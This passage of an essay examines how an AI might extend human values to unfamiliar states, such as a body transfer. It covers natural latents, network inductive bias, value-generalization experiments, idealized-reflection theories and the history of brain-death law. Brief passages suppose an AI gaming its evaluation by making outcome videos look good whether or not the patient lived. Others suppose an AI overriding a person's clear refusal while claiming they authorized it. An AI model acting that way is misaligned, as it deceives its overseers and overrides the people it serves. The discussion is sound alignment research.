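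"The person survives" looks like a natural latent in familiar cases. Let X₁ be a scan of the patient's body after an operation and X₂ an interview about their past. Either is normally enough to show whether the patient survived, and if they did, the scan is little help in predicting their answers. This could explain why a human and an AI with very different models would both have the concept, and why value transfer works for ordinary patients.

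After Option B, however, the scan and the interview give opposite results. Redundancy requires them to agree with probability 1, so "the person survives" can be a natural latent only if cases like B have probability zero under the distribution that the human and the AI share. The theorem guarantees nothing about events with probability zero, because a latent can take any value there without breaking either condition. In such cases, the human could follow the scan and the AI the interview, and both would still have a natural latent.

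Allowing for small errors doesn't help. If mixed cases occur once in a million operations, a disagreement about all of them adds only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty. Two concepts of survival could therefore match almost perfectly by this measure and still imply opposite answers for every body transfer.

If body transfers became common, people and AIs might share a new distribution that included transfers. "Same body" and "same memories" could then become separate natural latents, each with its own evidence. This would give people and AIs reliable terms for discussing Option B, but it would not determine which concept should keep the value of 10. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong uses temperature as an example of a concept with more than one successor, including the quantity that physicists define and the experience of feeling hot or cold.

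The theorem also requires the agents to agree about at least one pair of observables. They can disagree about everything else, which helps because an AI with a much finer model would probably predict many things better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell add that some pairs of observables have no natural latent.

### How trained networks extend values

Most AI systems generalize from examples without calculating K or searching for natural latents. Training adjusts a neural network until it fits its examples, and the network then produces some output for any input. Many functions fit the same examples, and the network's architecture, data and training method determine which one it learns. Researchers call its tendency to learn some of these functions rather than others its inductive bias. A network trained on human values therefore extends them to unfamiliar cases, whether or not anyone has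 thought about how it should.

Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI have tried to make the alternative rules visible. One of their data sets contains pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and of people who aren't smiling with the word "sad". A classifier could learn to use either the faces or the words. Their approach is to produce several candidate rules when the face and the word in a new picture don't match, instead of silently continuing with one.

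A simpler data set shows one handwritten digit above another. The training pictures show either two zeros, labeled "zero", or two ones, labeled "one". People see two possible rules, which are to go by the top digit or by the bottom one. But a network could also use the upper left curve of the top zero, or any of hundreds of other details. Armstrong reports that unlabeled pictures can show which rules are worth considering. If many of them have a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits. Other distinctions become useful if the pictures include digits whose left and right halves don't match.

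In the same way, records of patients who had kept their memories in new bodies would suggest that body and memories are separate candidates, even if nobody had said what those outcomes were worth. The AI could then ask a human to choose from a short list. It would need to ask because the records wouldn't show which candidate to choose, just as the unlabeled pictures don't show whether the top or bottom digit is the right answer.

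Armstrong argues from history that people can extend a moral idea well. "All men are created equal" did not originally cover votes for women, but he sees a fairly straight line from one to the other. He also acknowledges that such extensions can fail. Calling this extension a success means judging it by the values it produced, and many people in 1776 would have judged it differently.

Researchers can test how training a language model on one value affects its other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its AI, Claude, should behave. They trained four open models, each on one value at a time, and measured how strongly each resulting model followed all 66. They used two training methods, one with pairs of answers in which one answer fitted the value clearly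 better, and one with examples of answers that followed the value.

To measure the effects, they generated 11,188 short scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and had a language model score what each trained model did. Let a be the model's score on some value before training on another value, and a′ its score afterward. The size of the effect is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

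For example, if training on honesty raises a model's score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8, the training has closed half of the remaining gap and the effect is 0.5. If the score instead falls to 0.3, the effect is −0.5.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value reached 0.45. No measure of similarity could have done better than about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty can affect fairness more than the reverse. The better method still leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the comparison suggests that people can't tell how a network will extend a value from the value's definition. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be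 more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which few people would expect from the word "empathy".

These patterns also seem to be shared between models. When Liu and colleagues compared how their models represented the relationships between values, the average correlation was 0.84. This is some evidence for the kind of common structure that Wentworth and Lorell describe, although the models probably learned from much of the same text.

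The choice of training examples matters too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people about ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' misbehavior on a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

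These experiments with language models all use unfamiliar situations that human concepts still describe. Each of Liu and colleagues' scenarios is a paragraph of ordinary language, and a judge can say which action is the honest one. Researchers can't score a model's answer about Option B this way unless people have already decided what B is worth. Good results on such tests are therefore evidence that a network extends values sensibly to new states that human concepts cover, but much weaker evidence about states they don't cover, where it will produce an answer just as readily.

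### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

The simplest rule does not limit how bad the results can be. If the AI's language happens to favor memories and the human would have said that B is worth 0, the AI gives up an option worth 6 for one worth 0. The danger is greater if the simplest rule is something like the human simulator. An AI that used it to choose plans would do best by making the videos look good, whether or not the patient was alive.

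This approach is very competitive because the AI gets a value for every state, never has to stop and takes up nobody's time. No program can calculate K exactly for every rule, but trained networks already have an inductive bias, so their developers don't have to add one. The approach is also hard to avoid, because a network will extend values in its own way unless its developers add some other procedure.

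The result is faithful only to the extent that human judgments have shaped the language or the training data. Few patients could check the weight the AI gives to the "same body" rule, but they could answer the underlying question of how much their body matters to them.

Simplicity is more reliable for listing candidate rules than for choosing among them. If switching languages changes a rule's length by only a few bits, a rule 100 bits longer than its rivals, such as one with an exception for the first Tuesday of 2031, will get almost no weight in either language. The rules about body, memories and awareness are so close in length that a few bits can change which is shortest, so the AI needs the human's own judgment to choose among them.

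## Asking what the human would conclude after ideal reflection

An AI could ask the human how much the body matters, but the human's current answer might come from ignorance, fear or haste. Idealization replaces that answer with the one the human would reach with more knowledge and better reflection. The AI predicts what this improved version of the human would say about the uncovered state and uses that judgment as the state's value, rather than extending the value function itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a whole world as how good a person would judge it to be after ideal reflection.

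The definition doesn't specify who starts reflecting, what knowledge they gain, how they are allowed to change, or what rule decides when they stop.

### Three ways to improve a judge

One family of answers, dispositional theories of value, analyzes value as a disposition in people to favor something under suitable conditions (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). In David Lewis's version (reprinted in Lewis, 1999), something is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and he thought conditions were ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully as possible. A patient who wants Option B, the new body, only out of panic, and wishes they didn't, does not value it in this sense.

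In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a definition that an AI could act on. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured together. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, which humanity's improved wishes could then replace.

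*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) precisely specified a goal of this kind. Roughly, a simulated person reflects in an imaginary environment with enormous resources, and the AI adopts whatever values they settle on. Christiano did not think this was an adequate way to control an AI. In an appendix to their work on the diamond in the vault, Christiano and colleagues later described a chain of delegates. A person considers the possible versions of themselves tomorrow and picks the one they would most trust to decide. That version picks a delegate in turn, and after many rounds the last delegate judges the AI's plan. The AI predicts each choice, so nobody has to carry out the process.

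| | Lewis | Yudkowsky | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting person | The speaker and people like them | All living humans | One person today |
| Added knowledge | A full and vivid idea of the thing in question | Relevant facts and arguments | Whatever each delegate learns |
| Permitted changes | Few beyond better imagining | Faster thinking, self-improvement, growing up together | Any change the previous delegate accepts |
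| Stopping rule | The person can imagine no more | Wishes agree, or the AI leaves the matter open | A long series of delegations |

### The human as a covered object

This approach is appealing for states that human concepts don't cover because those concepts may still describe the person judging the state. The human's model has nothing that corresponds to a person in a new body with their memories intact, but it does contain people who read, sleep, argue with friends and change their minds. To compare two possible delegates for tomorrow, the AI needs to answer only ordinary questions, such as whether each one had dinner and whether anyone hurt them.

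Christiano and colleagues therefore hope that an AI never has to answer a question like "Is Option B survival?" by itself. If the AI keeps people safe and gives them room to grow wiser, they can leave the hard questions to their future selves. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. On this plan, an AI would not perform body transfers until the delegates had formed a view about them.

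Christiano and colleagues also suggest checking that a reflection has stayed familiar by tracing where its conclusions came from. If a machine assembles a strawberry atom by atom, people may disagree about whether it is a strawberry. They can avoid the question by asking for one that grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the machine did. Similarly, a person might accept a changed opinion about new bodies if it came from a year of conversations, but reject the same opinion if nobody could explain its origin.

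### Can the improved human understand the state?

A delegate eventually has to judge Option B, and may need the AI's concepts to do so. Suppose the AI's model has no single thing called a body, only thousands of processes, many of which replace their own materials every few weeks. A human who learned to think this way might stop caring about bodies, or might start to care deeply about one process they had never heard of. In both cases they would have extended their old value to a finer model, which is the problem the AI was trying to avoid. The improved human now makes that extension, guided by their own habits of thought, but learning the concepts could also have changed what they value.

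Yudkowsky defines the distance of an improved judgment as how hard it would be to explain to the present person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument to agree. At a long distance, they would find the judgment incomprehensible. He would trust distant selves much more when they warn against something than when they recommend it. For example, if our distant descendants would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them.

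A judge who changes very little may not understand the state, but one who changes a great deal may become something that human concepts do not cover either. Christiano's simulated person is already a borderline case, because it has the original's memories but not their body. The AI has to assume that the person's values survived the move into a computer, and a human who would value Option B at 0 might reasonably doubt that. It need not claim that the simulation is the same person, since a good adviser can be someone else.

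Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raises a related difficulty for theories that define a person's good as whatever they would prefer with full information, and argues that these theories are unworkable. Someone comparing many possible lives could learn about them from descriptions, but a description may not convey what an unfamiliar life is like. If they live the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how they experience the later ones. A person who has lived in ten cities can no longer find out what it is like never to have left their village. They could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but we have little reason to trust the judgment of someone who has just recovered memories of so many lives.

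Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that character matters as well as memory. A shy person and a daring one notice and enjoy different things, so an adviser would have to take on many personalities to appreciate every life. The actual person could then ask why such a strange creature's verdict should count for them.

Most decisions don't require an adviser to take in every possible life, and a choice between Options A and B involves only a few. But someone who wakes in a new body with their memories and awareness intact will feel that they survived, whether the transfer preserved the original person or replaced them with someone new. The adviser would learn about pain, strength and the faces of friends by living through Option B, but that experience couldn't settle whether the human should call the result survival.

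### Why should an improved judgment count?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, challenges the assumption that better conditions give a judgment more authority. We usually prefer a judgment made under good conditions because it is more likely to be right. To learn the time, we ask someone who can see the clock clearly. But theories that define value by ideal reflection say that the improved person's judgment is what makes a thing valuable, so there is no independent fact about value for that person to get right. The usual reason for improving the judge is therefore unavailable, and defenders of these theories need a different one.

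The usual reason for asking what the human would conclude after ideal reflection still holds for values they already have but haven't expressed. There is a fact about what they care about, and a calm, informed answer is better evidence of it than a frightened one. Enoch's challenge applies to values that are still undetermined.

Sobel replied that desires concern their objects as they really are. If the human rejects Option B because they falsely believe it causes constant pain, they are rejecting something other than Option B, and correcting the belief respects what they wanted. This justifies giving the judge more information, but it doesn't obviously justify making the judge more patient or empathetic, because a patient person and an impatient one can know the same facts about the same operation.

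A different reply compares value with color. Perhaps being red is just looking red to ordinary people in good light. Someone who sees a red coat under a green lamp can still be mistaken about its color, so a property can depend on our responses without every response being correct. The comparison is weaker where people disagree about which conditions are good. We know to judge a coat's color in daylight, but nobody has identified the equivalent conditions for judging a new body. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch answers Sobel and maintains that the challenge has not been met.

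### Who chooses the procedure?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among procedures and finds problems with all of them. One is that some procedure might be best regardless of anyone's attitudes. The most promising candidate for such a procedure is giving the person full information, but that doesn't determine how they should weigh two things they want for their own sake. A patient could know everything about both operations and still be torn between loyalty to their body and their wish to go on living.

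The human's present attitudes might determine the procedure instead. They could ask for a year of reading or a debate among their friends. But they may be torn about this too, or ask for something unwise, such as a reflection that ends as soon as it confirms what they already think. If their present choice of procedure can't be wrong, it has an authority that their other opinions lack, and Carlsmith sees no clear reason for that.

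It is circular to define the right procedure as the one the human would choose after ideal reflection. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. Requiring only that people endorse a procedure after going through it is too weak, because brainwashing could pass that test. The patient in the new body, for example, will probably be glad of the transfer once it is over and recommend the reflection that led to it.

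A chain of delegates can break the circle by taking small steps. The person starts with changes that almost anyone would welcome, such as a night's sleep or a chance to talk to a doctor, and the slightly improved person chooses the next one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that small errors could accumulate. If each of 100 delegates had a 1 percent chance of choosing a successor with badly distorted values, the chain would go wrong about 63 percent of the time. They answer that people already take this risk in ordinary life, where each day's choices affect who they will be tomorrow. But in ordinary life people don't have to bind themselves today to the opinions of someone a hundred steps away.

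A person's conclusions could also depend on where they start and the order in which they learn things. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who knows that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn them into an egoist. The change might be an insight or a kind of brainwashing, and the altruist can't tell which by predicting that they would approve of it afterward. Yudkowsky raises the same possibility for the designers' choices. Different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each stable, or they might all lead to nearly the same one.

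### Death after the ventilator

Doctors and lawmakers have already had to reflect on the concept of death, because its usual signs stopped occurring together. Before mechanical ventilators spread in the 1950s, a dying person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide which of them defined death. A ventilator can keep a heart beating long after the brain has stopped working.

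In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead if they showed no responses, movements, breathing or reflexes and nothing had changed a day later. The committee gave two practical reasons: the patients were a burden on families and hospitals, and the old definition caused disputes about organs for transplants. In 1981 a presidential commission recommended a model law for the US states, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped.

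Every US state now accepts brain death in some form, so doctors can switch off a brain-dead patient's ventilator, and surgeons can transplant organs from a donor whose heart still beats. The law is also clear that a patient who has permanently lost awareness but breathes without help is alive.

The law has changed less than the reasons given for it. The commission argued that the brain makes the body work as a single organism. The neurologist Alan Shewmon then collected cases in which bodies kept functioning for months or years after a diagnosis of brain death. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics kept the brain standard but argued instead that a patient with neither consciousness nor any drive to breathe no longer does the basic work of a living thing. The two reasons support the same verdict on most patients, but they may support different verdicts on the next unfamiliar case.

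Some patients who meet the usual tests for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control hormones, so they haven't lost all brain functions. When the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set out to revise the act, its members and observers disagreed about these patients. They also disagreed about whether doctors need consent to test for brain death, whether families may reject the brain standard, and whether a loss of function counts if doctors could reverse it but won't try. In September 2023 the commission paused the project without agreeing on a new text.

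Groups still disagree about whether particular people are dead. In December 2013 doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead by the brain standard. Her family believed she was alive and moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people refuse that standard on religious grounds. Her body remained on a ventilator there until 2018. The standard also differs between countries. British doctors test for loss of function in the brainstem, whereas US law refers to the entire brain.

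An AI in 1950 that predicted what people would conclude about death, given all the facts, could have got much of this right. But it would have had no single answer about Jahi McMath, because people who knew the facts of her case disagreed. The real committees were far from ideal because they had limited time and some of their members wanted more organs for transplants. Better reflection might remove some of the disagreement. It might also lead people to stop looking for one answer and decide separately when treatment should end, when surgeons may take organs and when a spouse becomes a widow. The improved human in the running example could likewise refuse to give Option B a single number.

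### When reflections disagree

In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. These theories define a value as whatever would draw a certain response from us, so it is unclear what counts as a value when people would respond differently. Smith, in the 1989 symposium, notes that a defender of such a theory can hold that no value judgments are true. An AI would still have to decide how to treat the patient.

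Suppose that every acceptable way of reflecting ends by valuing Option B at either 10 or 0, and that a share p of them end at 10. B's average value is then 10p, so B beats Option A, the operation worth 6, only if p is above 0.6. But averaging is only one way to combine the results:

| Rule for combining the reflections | The AI chooses B if |
|---|---|
| Average their values | p is above 0.6 |
| Take a majority vote between A and B | p is above 0.5 |
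| Require every reflection to favor B | p is 1 |

If p is 0.55, voting selects B and averaging selects A. The human's reflections can't settle which rule to use unless they all lead to the same one.

The share p also depends on how the AI counts procedures, just as the average over the 18 extensions depended on how finely the AI divided the features. If reading leads to 0, while talking with family and spending time with people who have new bodies both lead to 10, p is ⅔ and B wins. If the AI counts reading fiction and reading medical reports as two procedures, p falls to ½ and A wins.

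Someone who has no view about new bodies may have nothing to lose by following the predicted reflections. If the reflections converge, the person gains a better answer, and if they don't, no answer was better than another. But a human who is already firmly attached to their body does have something to lose, because an arbitrary reflection could lead them to give up that attachment.

Averaging is more useful as a defense against manipulation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a marketer whose ten-second advertisement leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer sees nothing wrong in their own history. But beforehand they would have had no preference between this advertisement and many others, and after almost any of the others they would have thought the paperclips a bad idea. If one film in 1,000 would persuade the patient that Option B is worth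 10, and the other 999 would leave them thinking it is worth 0, B's average value is only 0.01.

The defense fails if the unusual film is the only accurate one. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case, in which people stay sane in normal air but slowly go mad in most other mixtures of gases, so the average opinion is mad. They would let the AI depart from the average when one situation is most like the ones humans are adapted to. That is a good reason to let the patient think in ordinary air, with their friends nearby, but it doesn't show which film about body transfer is fair.

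Reflection can rule out some options even when different ways of reflecting lead to different conclusions. Carlsmith points out that almost none of the people he might plausibly become would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those people disagreed about much else. In the running example, an AI could similarly rule out an operation that the human would condemn after every acceptable form of reflection.

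Carlsmith's last objection would remain even if all the reflections agreed. Suppose someone believes that the right choice is whatever they would choose with full information. Once they have full information, this belief gives them no guidance, because the right choice is whatever they choose and they haven't chosen yet. Carlsmith thinks that at some point a person has to create part of their values by choosing, rather than only discovering them. He would treat his imagined improved selves as advisers whom he may follow or reject.

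A defender can reply that the improved human only forms a preference, which the AI reads off, and never has to predict themselves. This avoids the circularity, but it doesn't explain why the actual human must accept the result. If the AI announced that the patient's better self had chosen a new body, the patient could understand the reasons and still refuse without being mistaken about any fact.

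### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

An AI that mispredicts what a person would conclude after ideal reflection may override their clear refusal and claim that they authorized it. Yudkowsky sees this danger among humans, and he thinks that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept their answer. He applies different precautions to a powerful AI, which he thinks shouldn't grant every dangerous wish a person insists on. When the wishes it tries to predict are too unpredictable or contradictory, his AI leaves the problem open, calls a programmer or shuts down, so in those cases it is only as safe as an AI that abstains or defers. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the whole approach only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal.

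Predicting what people would conclude takes less of their time than having them reflect, so idealization is more competitive than deferring. Christiano and colleagues also argue that the AI would rarely need to know what distant delegates will think. It could keep people safe, gather resources on their behalf and wait. They assume that this is fairly easy and that people can accept a long wait. Neither assumption holds for a patient who will die this week, so the AI needs a prediction about Option B now.

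Idealization is most faithful when it corrects a false belief or works out a view the human already nearly holds. The further the result is from the human's current views, the more it depends on the four design choices. For example, the designer's choice of reading list may determine what the human concludes.

People could test some of the AI's predictions. The AI could write down what it expects a person to think about new bodies after a month of study, and keep the prediction sealed so that it doesn't influence them. Repeating this with many people would show how well the AI predicts a month's reflection, and whether different reading lists lead to different conclusions. It would show much less about how well the AI predicts a thousand years of reflection by someone who thinks faster and uses concepts that no human has. An AI that merely predicted what people find persuasive could pass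 every one-month test, and nobody could wait for the longer reflection to find out whether it was right. For a judgment at a short distance, though, the AI can check more directly by explaining the judgment to the human and seeing whether they agree.
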